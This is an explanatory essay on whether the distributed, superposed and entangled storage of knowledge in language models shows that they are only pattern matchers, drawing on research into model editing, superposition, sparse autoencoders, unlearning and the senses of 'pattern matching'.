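# Whether distributed, entangled representations in language models show they are pattern matchers

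## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, so they must carry information about the world in some form. That information is spread over billions of numbers rather than stored as a readable list of facts, and each number also plays a part in answers about other things. Some people take this as a sign that the models have no beliefs, follow no rules, and only match patterns. Attempts to change or delete single facts often go wrong, which can look like further evidence.

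A database can store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as a row with "Eiffel Tower" in one field and "Paris" in the next. If someone overwrites "Paris" with "Rome", the old value is gone and every later query for the tower's city returns "Rome". The row for the Colosseum doesn't change. If another row lists the Seine as the tower's nearest river, that doesn't change either, unless a programmer has linked the two rows.

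A language model has no single field for the tower's location, as a database does. To change where the model places the tower, an engineer has to alter some of the numbers that produce the answer, and those numbers help produce other answers too. This partly works. The philosopher Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a model's internals so that it placed the tower in Berlin. When the edited model described the walk to the tower, the route passed the Brandenburg Gate, a detail no one had written in. But such edits do not always carry over when the question is reworded, and some disrupt unrelated answers. A database edit avoids these problems but doesn't update anything that follows from the new fact, as a model edit sometimes does, so it isn't obvious which is more like changing a mind.

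### How a model gets from the prompt to "Paris"

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome on. The weights are learned during training and contain the model's lasting knowledge. Activations are the numbers the units compute while the model processes a particular input. "What the model knows about the Eiffel Tower" can therefore mean either something lasting in the weights or a pattern of activations that appears when the tower comes up.

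Training starts from ordinary text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower slightly changes many weights, and sentences about Rome or bread change many of the same ones. The training program never writes "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" into a specific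 location.

Most current language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Roughly, when a transformer processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an embedding layer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention then updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, taking more from the relevant ones, so the vector at "Tower" also reflects "Eiffel". The feed-forward layer works on each vector separately. Budding reports evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack act somewhat like a memory, taking in the pattern for a subject and producing a pattern that reflects the subject's properties, such as its location. Later layers build on this, and the last one converts the final vector into probabilities, with "Paris" ranked highest.

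Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner warn against inferring that because a model learned by predicting tokens, all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason. They call this the redescription fallacy. The later training has goals besides predicting tokens. More fundamentally, knowing the objective a system was trained on isn't enough to know which mechanisms it developed.

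### What it means for a model to represent something

Engineers often use "represent" for any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input, but philosophers usually require more. Millière and Buckner give two main conditions. The internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state alters the behaviour in a fitting way. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong, since otherwise it is merely an effect of whatever caused it.

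The worked example is grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To find out whether the model represents the subject as plural, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read "singular" or "plural" from the activations. Then they erase that information and check whether the model picks the wrong verb. They also examine cases where the model already picks the wrong verb. In those cases, the probe should read the wrong number, and correcting the activations should correct the verb.

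A pattern spread across thousands of units can meet these conditions, because none of them requires the information to be stored in a separate location. Meeting them is not enough for belief, however. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree has no beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that models have representational states, and points out that even in minds with beliefs, many representational states are not beliefs. Crediting a model with beliefs therefore requires a further argument, and so does denying that it has them because of how it stores information.

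### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Knowledge in language models is distributed and entangled: each item depends on many weights, and each weight serves many items.
2. A system that stores knowledge this way has no separate beliefs, rules or models of the world.
3. A system without separate beliefs, rules or models of the world is a pattern matcher.

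Therefore language models are pattern matchers.

No well-known text seems to state this whole argument. Writers usually leave the inference implicit, or accept one or two of the premises and reach the conclusion on other grounds.

*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay from the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, states the claim about storage clearly. It says that a network, unlike a database, has no specific spot for the Eiffel Tower's location, and summarises the idea as "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." On this view, a question about the tower starts a path through the space of possible activations, and the path reliably ends in the region that yields "Paris". The summary is slightly overstated, since the weights that produce the path are certainly stored, and the essay itself allows for local edits that change the model's behaviour on a small neighbourhood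 of prompts. The essay denies only that the fact has a separate record, and people who disagree about most other points accept this.

The scholarly argument closest to the inference from how a model stores information to its lack of rules is one that the philosopher Martin Davies made about neural networks in 1990, which Budding reconstructs. Davies asked when a network has tacit knowledge of a rule, which takes more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule but doesn't require the rule to be written out. He required the behaviour to have a common cause. If a network answers ten differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", one internal mechanism should be responsible for all ten answers. A network that had memorised ten separate question-and-answer pairs would not qualify, even if every answer was correct. Davies thought one mechanism could handle all ten questions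 only if their internal representations shared some property that triggered it. But distributed representations change with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Without a shared property, a common cause is not guaranteed, so Davies denied that such networks have tacit knowledge.

Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. Transformers give words of similar meaning similar vectors, and that similarity may be enough to engage the same mechanism. She takes the editing experiments as preliminary support, because an edit made with one wording tends to change the answers to other wordings, as expected if the answers share a cause. She acknowledges that the edits are imperfect, that the model was an early one, and that a replication found that edits at other locations worked about as well. Still, her reply means that experiments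 can test the inference from how a model stores information to the claim that it lacks rules. Davies's own standard also concerned causes, and he would have accepted a network whose mechanisms corresponded to the facts, wherever in the network they were.

The step from missing world models to pattern matching is easier to find. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) presents two rival hypotheses. Either language models are "sophisticated pattern matchers", with a vast collection of statistical correlations and no coherent grasp of what produced the data, or they form an internal model of the world. The paper sides with world models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, comes close to joining this step to a claim about storage. He writes in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that language models lack both a database of records and a world model, and instead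 know which words predict which others. But he argues mainly from their errors, such as an invented biography of the actor Harry Shearer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander also reconstructs the reasoning as an argument from errors. On his account, ridiculous mistakes show that a model lacks world-modelling, and without it even a model that answered everything would be doing something like looking answers up in a giant table. Alexander replies that people, too, have world models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work.

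Distributed storage settles little on its own, as an exchange between Marcus and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shows. Hinton had argued that the models cannot be pasting together text from the web, because they store only weights and no text. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus accepts that the text is not literally stored, but he describes pastiche as something distributed storage produces. He says the models break their inputs into many small distributed pieces and sometimes reconstruct the originals, and he points to newspaper articles that ChatGPT reproduced at length.

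### Where the argument is under strain

Much of the argument depends on what "separate" means. If premise 2 means only that the model has no separately stored beliefs or rules, it follows easily from premise 1. But premise 3 then has to mean that anything without separately stored beliefs is a pattern matcher, which few people would accept without more argument. A pocket calculator, for example, has no entry for 17 × 24 = 408. It works out the answer by a rule, so we should expect the entry to be missing. If premise 2 means instead that the model has no beliefs, rules or world models at all, premise 3 becomes more plausible, but premise 2 no longer follows easily from premise 1.

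The popular version shifts between these readings. In *LLMs Do Not Remember Facts, They Encode Patterns*, a post on an engineer's personal site, tsp (2026) compares a database row for Vienna with a language model. tsp finds no explicit facts or rules inside the model and concludes that it is a "pattern engine". But tsp also says that models apply patterns of reasoning to problems they have not seen before, so "pattern" here includes much of what other people would call understanding.

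Proposed tests for belief tend not to mention how beliefs are stored. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein take seriously both the possibility that models represent whether sentences are true and the possibility that they do not. As Millière and Buckner summarise their standards, a belief-like state should track truth, cohere with other such states, be readable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model produces. Current measurement methods do not meet these standards, so whether models have beliefs remains open. A distributed state could still meet all four standards, and storing a state separately would not guarantee that it meets them.

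Separate storage does not guarantee thought either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each input in a huge database of possible exchanges and returning the listed reply. Each exchange has its own entry, which an engineer could edit without changing the others. Block offered it as an example of a machine that would seem intelligent in conversation but would not be intelligent.

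People usually offer the difficulty of editing and unlearning (making a trained model lose chosen knowledge while it keeps the rest) as evidence for premise 1, because if changing one fact damages others, the facts presumably share weights. The conclusion then still needs premises 2 and 3. Sometimes people take the difficulty as direct evidence about belief. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Diab, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) asked whether changing one belief in a model correctly changes the beliefs it entails, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones. This is a reasonable test, since they count logical consistency among the marks of belief. But a bad result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack connected beliefs, or it may have them and the edit may have been clumsy.

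Language models are pattern matchers in some sense, because networks detect patterns in their input and respond to them. Calling a model "just a pattern matcher" further implies that it only recites what it has memorised, contains no general procedure, and will fail on anything unlike its training data. Each of these empirical claims needs its own evidence. Millière and Buckner note, for instance, that models memorise some training text word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They take more seriously the sceptical view that models succeed close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. The layout of the weights cannot establish this view, which is a claim about performance.

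### Three complaints that travel together

People who cite distributed, entangled representations to argue that language models are pattern matchers may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one need not support the others.

One complaint is that the model has no discrete beliefs. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues along these lines that current models do not internally represent propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. The paper starts from the models' false statements and what might explain them. Marcus has a similar lack in mind when, in a short piece on human and machine error, he calls for AI in which "facts are first-class citizens". Whether this complaint holds depends on whether researchers find internal states that function as beliefs.

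Another is that the model splits one concept into pieces. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, study the well-known failure in which a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" does badly at completing "Mary Stone's husband is". They conjecture that the model forms one representation of a person when it reads about them and another when it has to predict them as an answer, and that it does not link the two, which leaves its knowledge fragmented. This would be the opposite problem from entanglement, where different concepts share too much of their representation.

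Wang and Sun also found that the failure is not built into the transformer. They trained small transformers on invented facts in which each person and relation had its own single vector instead of a name. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction, scoring from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. The setting is artificial, but the result suggests that the failure comes from the way models build concepts out of names.

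The remaining complaint is that nobody can change the model's knowledge cleanly. The ICLR Blogposts essay argues that many routes through the network lead to "Paris", so a single update rarely closes them all and the old answer can return. Forgetting, on this account, is closer to suppression than to deletion. Changing a relation such as "capital of" can also shift a whole region of related answers. The essay reports no experiments of its own, but Wang and Sun give a small derivation that shows how one kind of interference arises. Suppose one layer produces the vectors for two concepts, a and b, from hidden activations α and β through the same output weights. Let g and h be the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b, that is, the directions in which each vector would raise the loss. Holding α and β fixed, one training step of size η changes a by

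Δa = −η‖α‖² g − η(α·β) h

The first term is the correction that a needs. The other is an unwanted change to a from b's correction, proportional to the overlap α·β between the two activation patterns. It is zero if the patterns do not overlap. The patterns for two people with similar names may overlap a good deal, and then learning something about one person disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

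Wang and Sun add that this entanglement does harm only during learning. Once the weights are fixed, shared structure between concepts is often useful because it makes storage and retrieval more efficient. A fact can also be hard to change even when beliefs are discrete. For example, if a firm keeps copies of one ledger in ten offices and a clerk corrects only one, the old figure will come back from the others.

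## Distributed, superposed, entangled and fractured storage

Premise 1 is that knowledge in language models is distributed and entangled. People also call it superposed or fractured. The four words name different properties, and a network can have one without another, but people sometimes use them as synonyms.

### Hinton's account of distributed representation

The standard definition of a distributed representation goes back to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, the network has one unit for each thing, say one for chimpanzees and one for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Both conditions are required, so a thousand redundant units that all respond only to chimpanzees would still be a local representation.

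A pattern exists in such a network only while it is active. The weights remain, and they can recreate the pattern when part of it appears. Each weight helps to recreate many patterns, which is most of premise 1.

In the chapter's main example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of the same units are active for gorillas, so the network also treats gorillas as somewhat more likely to like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the link between onions and the units that all apes share. Onions stay linked mainly to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

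Generalisation follows from the overlap between patterns, so nobody had to program it as a separate step. When the items are unrelated, the same overlap causes harmful effects called interference. Hinton and colleagues note that patterns at right angles to each other would prevent interference, but the network would then also stop generalising from chimpanzees to gorillas. So at least some of the spillover that troubles people who edit models comes from the same overlap that lets models make sensible guesses. How sensible the guesses are depends on which patterns overlap. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton noted that the experimenter had chosen suitably similar patterns by hand in many early demonstrations.

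The 1986 chapter also describes distributed representations as one way to build rule systems or networks of linked concepts out of neuron-like units, and warns against treating them as an alternative to either.

### A memory small enough to work by hand

A linear associative memory shows where interference comes from. It stores pairs of vectors, each with a key (the input) and a value (the desired output). This is a simplified picture of the memory-like feed-forward layers in a transformer.

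To store three pairs, multiply each value by its key and add up the results in a single grid of weights:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Here v kᵀ is the grid that results from multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k. To recall a value, multiply W by a key. The output contains each stored value, scaled by the overlap (the dot product) between its key and the key that came in. Take these keys, each of length 1:

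k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), k₃ = (0, 1)

The overlap between k₁ and k₂ is 0.6, between k₂ and k₃ it is 0.8, and k₁ and k₃ are at right angles, so theirs is 0. Recall then gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.6v₂

Wk₂ = 0.6v₁ + v₂ + 0.8v₃

Wk₃ = 0.8v₂ + v₃

Each of the three answers includes part of another pair's value. If the values are v₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1), v₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and v₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1), the four rows of W are (1.6, 1.8), (0.4, 0.2), (1.6, −0.2) and (0.4, −1.8). The 1.6 in the top row is 1 from the first pair plus 0.6 from the second. Each of the eight weights combines contributions from two pairs.

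The memory still works if a cleanup step replaces each output with the stored value that matches it best. The match scores between the output for k₁ and the three stored values are 1, 0.6 and 0. For k₂ they are 0.6, 1 and 0.8, and for k₃ they are 0, 0.8 and 1, so the best match is the right value every time.

A better choice of weights could not remove the interference with these keys. Since k₂ = 0.6k₁ + 0.8k₃, any linear memory's output for k₂ must be 0.6 times its output for k₁ plus 0.8 times its output for k₃. If those two outputs are exactly right, the output for k₂ is 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₃, which would equal v₂ only by chance. The same problem arises in larger memories. Once keys outnumber dimensions, at least one key is a weighted sum of others, so the memory's outputs for those other keys determine its output for that one.

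This argument doesn't depend on what the vectors represent. The interference would be the same whether they encoded a phone book, a set of chess openings or the laws of mechanics. So we can't determine from interference alone whether a system understands what it has stored.

The memory also shows when one answer can be edited without changing the others. Suppose someone wants k₁ to return a new value u instead of v₁. The obvious edit adds (u − v₁)k₁ᵀ to the weights, which corrects the answer to k₁ but also shifts the answer to k₂ by 0.6(u − v₁). Wang and Sun derived the same kind of overlap term for a training step. If the memory holds only the first two pairs, replacing k₁ in the edit with (1, −0.75) leaves the answer to k₂ unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. If the memory also holds k₃, no such edit exists, because any change to the weights that preserves the answers to k₂ and k₃ also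 preserves the answer to k₁.

### Superposition

Would training ever produce such a crowded arrangement? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs x made up of n features, where each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the features into m dimensions and then tried to rebuild them:

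h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b lets the network remove small positive errors too. The training loss weighted some features more heavily than others.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were often active. As they became rarer, it stored additional features along directions that were no longer at right angles, which is called superposition. The additional features came first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more elaborate arrangements as the features became rarer still. With five features in two dimensions, the directions can form a regular pentagon.

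Rarity helps because two features interfere only when both are active. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either on or off, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first feature is on, and if h is −1, the second is. Mistakes occur only when both are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 95% of the variation in each, while the best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A researcher who used only a linear probe could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network barely represents these features.

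The survey's definition of superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would count. A few overlapping features in a layer with dimensions to spare also satisfy this definition, but most people have in mind the case with more features than dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, with each pair counted twice, add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For three directions in a plane the minimum is 1.5, and spacing them 120° apart achieves it. The keys in the memory above total 2, so they overlap more than necessary. But with the 120° spacing, three equally active features cancel out exactly, and no decoder can tell that state from one in which nothing is active.

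Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in some networks, but they called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. The usual evidence for superposition in language models is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that when there are more features than neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron. But not every polysemantic neuron has this cause. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though every feature could have had its own dimension, because random starting weights happened to assign several features to one neuron. No one has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

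### The choice of units

Whether a representation is distributed also depends on what you count as a unit. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relationship between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons. They compare the word to "moving", which also describes something relative to something else.

Suppose two neurons each carry one feature, so the features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, and anyone who examines neurons one by one will find a distributed code. But each feature still has a single direction, the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original code exactly.

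Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, sets this rotated case aside as trivial and divides the rest into compositional and dense codes. To represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a purely local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and "red square" activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, but it generally has no neuron or direction that means "red".

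People call both of the smaller codes distributed. In the compositional code, whatever the network learns about red squares through the "red" neuron also applies to red circles. The dense code lacks this advantage but takes up less space. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for space, because features that combine freely can't also be packed tightly. The two can still coexist to some extent if only a few features are active at a time. So a network can be called distributed whether or not it is built from reusable parts.

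### Entangled and fractured

"Entangled" has two common uses. In research on unlearning, it mostly means shared structure. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, define it as the degree to which two domains of knowledge share representations, processing pathways or parameters. In this sense, entanglement between a model's knowledge of chimpanzees and its knowledge of gorillas may be good. The other use covers only unwanted influence between behaviours that should be independent, as when a change meant to alter a model's tone also makes its arithmetic worse. People who worry about fractured representations, where several disconnected mechanisms handle one concept, usually use the word in this second sense. Shared structure can cause unwanted influence, but finding the structure doesn't prove that the influence is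 unwanted.

The cases below separate the four properties, with entanglement meaning shared structure that makes a change to one thing affect the other.

| The network's storage is | but not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| distributed | superposed | Two features at right angles, rotated so that each covers the same two neurons |
| superposed | distributed | Two features on a single neuron, one as positive values and one as negative |
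| distributed | entangled | Two facts with keys (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Every weight can serve both facts, but an edit along one key leaves the other answer alone |
| superposed | entangled | Two features on a single neuron that never occur together. Later weights read the positive and negative values separately, so an edit to one set doesn't affect the other |
| entangled | fractured | One "ape" unit that supplies facts about both chimpanzees and gorillas |
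| fractured | distributed | One neuron that handles "6 × 7" and a separate neuron that handles "six times seven" |
| superposed | fractured | Five features in a plane, each with one direction that the network uses every time |

Fractured and entangled concepts also have to be corrected differently. Someone correcting a fractured concept has to find every copy of it, while someone correcting an entangled one has to avoid changing other concepts along with it.

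### One way to measure entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues wanted to measure how entangled two topics were in a model. They trained small language models on Wikipedia and compared articles on biology with articles on other subjects. For each article in a sample, they averaged the model's last-layer activations over the whole text and scaled the resulting vector to length 1, which represented the article as a point and each topic as a cloud of points.

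The Variance Entanglement Score, which comes from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, compares how widely the points spread within each cloud with how far apart the clouds are. A low score means tight, well-separated clouds. Suppose each article gave just one number. If the biology articles are at 1, 2 and 3 and the others are at 7, 8 and 9, the spread within each group is small compared with the gap of 6 between their averages, so the score is low. If the others are at 2, 3 and 4 instead, the spread is the same but the gap is only 1, so the score is much higher.

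A score of this kind can be very high even when a simple rule could tell the two groups apart, for example if one cloud formed a ring around the other and their averages coincided. Partly for this reason, it helps that Wybitul and colleagues also used two measures that compare the clouds as whole distributions. All three measures agreed on which models were more entangled, and unlearning generally did less collateral damage in the models with lower scores.

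A more basic limit is that the score measures activations, while the definition of entanglement also covers shared weights and pathways, which the score does not measure directly. Two topics can produce very different activations even when the model processes them with the same weights.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

If features lie along directions instead of neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most latents at zero. Ideally, each direction then corresponds to one feature.

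This method is useful in practice, but it doesn't settle what the features are. Many latents respond to recognisable things. The method also scales. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 and kept all but 7% of them in use. Later designs fix specific faults, such as absorption, where a latent for something general, such as "starts with L", fails to activate on certain words because a more specific latent activates instead. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, a design called Matryoshka, from Bussmann and colleagues (2025), cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05. But it did no better than other designs on board-game models, where the researchers knew the true features in advance.

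An autoencoder can score well without finding the directions that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from random starting values, and these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. In another experiment in the survey, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction that varied a lot but hardly affected the model's output. A version that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two latents for that cluster.

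Some features also don't fit the format of a sparse autoencoder, which assumes that each feature is one direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes that assumption. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take two dimensions. When researchers altered activations within those two dimensions, the model's answers changed on two test tasks. Such a circle could still come from several one-dimensional features compressed together.

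Related tools describe computation as well as activations. Transcoders are sparser substitutes that imitate a whole layer, and researchers use them to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached one answer. These graphs include separate nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Explaining the whole model is harder than explaining a single answer, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference in the weights as a central obstacle to doing so. Some methods split up the weights themselves, but so far researchers have demonstrated them only on a smaller scale.

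### How far premise 1 is true

The evidence on localisation looks contradictory partly because "where is this knowledge?" can mean several things: whether the information can be read from a few units, whether changing the activity of a few units changes what the model does, or whether altering a few weights changes what it knows. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the others.

Information is often easy to read from a model's neurons, but a neuron that is easy to read may not matter much to the model's performance. Gurnee and colleagues searched models from the Pythia family for neurons that track any of more than a hundred properties, and found single neurons that detect French text or program code. According to Shi and colleagues, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Presumably the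 larger model has many other units that carry the same information.

The evidence is less clear for individual facts. Dai and colleagues found neurons in BERT, an early language model, whose activity affected its answers about particular facts, and named them knowledge neurons. Niu and colleagues applied the same technique to grammar and found neurons for that too. Changing such neurons usually shifted the model's probabilities without changing its top answer. Chen and colleagues found that rewording a question can change which neurons matter for the same fact. These findings are evidence against each fact having its own neuron, though some neurons clearly matter more than others.

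Recall also takes several steps. In one account, early feed-forward layers add information about the subject, and attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) then pick out the requested property. Chughtai and colleagues found several different mechanisms contributing to the same answer. A fact recalled this way isn't stored in a single place, but some parts of the network contribute more than others to recalling it.

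Knowledge that is spread over many neurons can look compact in other units of analysis. Wu and colleagues studied how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, determines whether a price falls within a given range. Two yes-or-no variables, one for each end of the range, explained its behaviour well. Each variable was spread over many neurons, but the researchers could isolate it in a subspace (a limited set of directions) and change the model's answer by swapping the subspace's contents. Someone who looked only at individual neurons would have missed this very simple procedure.

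The places where intervening on activations most affects a model's recall of a fact are poor guides to the best place to edit the weights. Michaud and colleagues also report selectively removing skills that were spread through a network, so something doesn't have to be stored in one place to be removed.

So premise 1 holds for individual weights and, in most cases, for individual neurons. Larger parts of a network do specialise, and some variables turn out to be represented compactly once researchers find the right directions. Hinton and colleagues expected something similar in 1986, when they described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They meant that very different kinds of thing, such as images and sentence structures, would have separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each one. Language models don't divide up that neatly, but they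 don't spread everything across the whole network either.

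## What it means to call a system a pattern matcher

According to premise 3, a system without separate beliefs, rules or models of the world is a pattern matcher. People use "pattern matcher" in at least four senses, and the premise is more plausible in some than in others.

One question can illustrate all four. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, where is Chicago relative to Ali? It is still to the north, because turning around changes which way Ali faces but not where Ali or Chicago is. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, use questions like this to compare everyday reasoning in people and language models. A system could reach an answer in several ways, and critics have called most of them pattern matching.

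### Four senses of the phrase

In the simplest sense, a pattern matcher retrieves stored text. The question, or one very close to it, appeared in the system's training data, and the system returns the answer that came with it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggests that apparent reasoning may be this kind of retrieval, triggered by surface features of the prompt. It cites, among other evidence, the finding that small formatting changes can drastically alter a model's accuracy. That shows the model is brittle, but not that it is retrieving stored answers, because systems that work in some of the other ways described below would be brittle too.

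A better test of retrieval is a text that cannot have been in the training data. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in such texts with nonsense, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". Then they asked language models to translate the texts into English. They took one passage from a sports article on the day it was published. In the nonsense version, a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it guessed the wrong teams.

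These examples are hand-picked, but one clear success is enough to show that a model can do something other than return whole stored texts. The model may still have relied on stored phrases, since sports pages contain many sentences that give a player's receptions and yards, and the two numbers were still there and could have prompted one.

In another sense, a pattern matcher relies on which words occur together. "Turns around" often appears near "opposite", so such a system might well answer that Chicago is now to the south. Studdiford and Lupyan's example is a system that predicts a knocked-over glass will break merely because "glass" and "break" often occur together. If Ali bumps a lamp instead and the glass stays where it is, the system will still predict broken glass. The nonsense translations are also evidence against calling the model a pattern matcher in this sense, since most of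 the words whose co-occurrence could have guided it were missing.

A system can also generalise by swapping fragments it has seen behave alike. Suppose it has seen a question about Milwaukee with its answer, and "Milwaukee" and "Chicago" have always led to the same result in other sentences. It can then give the same answer when the question is about Chicago. This goes beyond retrieval because the Chicago question may be new to the system. The method can also take word order into account, which a record of co-occurrence ignores.

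Finally, a system's response may depend on the whole content of a problem instead of its abstract form. The question about Chicago brings to mind a map, where north stays fixed whichever way a person turns. The question about a painting to the north of Ali brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions. A system that responds to such cues will do better on the Chicago question than on the painting question, although the two have the same structure. Studdiford and Lupyan call this pattern matching, and they find it in people as well as models.

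A pattern matcher is usually contrasted with a system that follows a general procedure or has a model of the world. A general procedure ignores content. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that a calculator that can add 3 + 5 can also add 5 + 3, because its algorithm doesn't depend on the values. For the Chicago question, the procedure might be the rule that turning on the spot changes nobody's position, which applies equally well to cities and paintings. A system with a world model would instead track where Ali and Chicago are and which way Ali is facing, update that direction when Ali turns, and get the answer from the result. The relation "north of" would work the same way whatever two things it related, a property that philosophers and psychologists call role-filler independence.

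Retrieval is plainly different from both matching on the whole content and following a rule. Those two are harder to tell apart, because patterns can be very abstract. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas draw on a theory of grammar in which patterns range from single words, through idioms with a gap to fill, to templates such as subject–verb–object–object. A system that recognises such a template whatever words fill it is close to applying a rule. They conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it, so calling a system a pattern matcher in their sense is hardly a criticism.

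### A task and the ways of doing it

Kelly objects in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that the phrase "pattern matcher" describes the task a language model is trained to do, but almost nothing about how the model does it. He relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels of explanation for information-processing systems.

Sorting a list of names illustrates the three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, which here is putting names into alphabetical order. The algorithmic level covers how the system solves the problem, including the steps and the representations they work on. The system might insert each name at the right place among those already sorted, or split the list in two, sort each half and merge them. The implementation level covers what physically carries out the steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper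 on assessing AI consciousness, gives Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person with index cards as examples. Either sorting method could run on any of the three, so nobody can work out the method just from knowing that the list came out sorted or that a person with index cards did it.

Kelly thinks two of the levels are fairly well understood for language models. The task is to predict the next token, and the implementation is a transformer running on parallel hardware. The procedure the model uses to do the task is much less clear. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training sets billions of numbers automatically, so the procedure behind a decision is hard to make out. Kelly compares the phrase "pattern matching" to a description of a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river has the tributaries it has. He says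 the phrase leaves out, among other things, mechanisms that researchers have found inside models, such as attention heads that continue a sequence begun earlier in the prompt.

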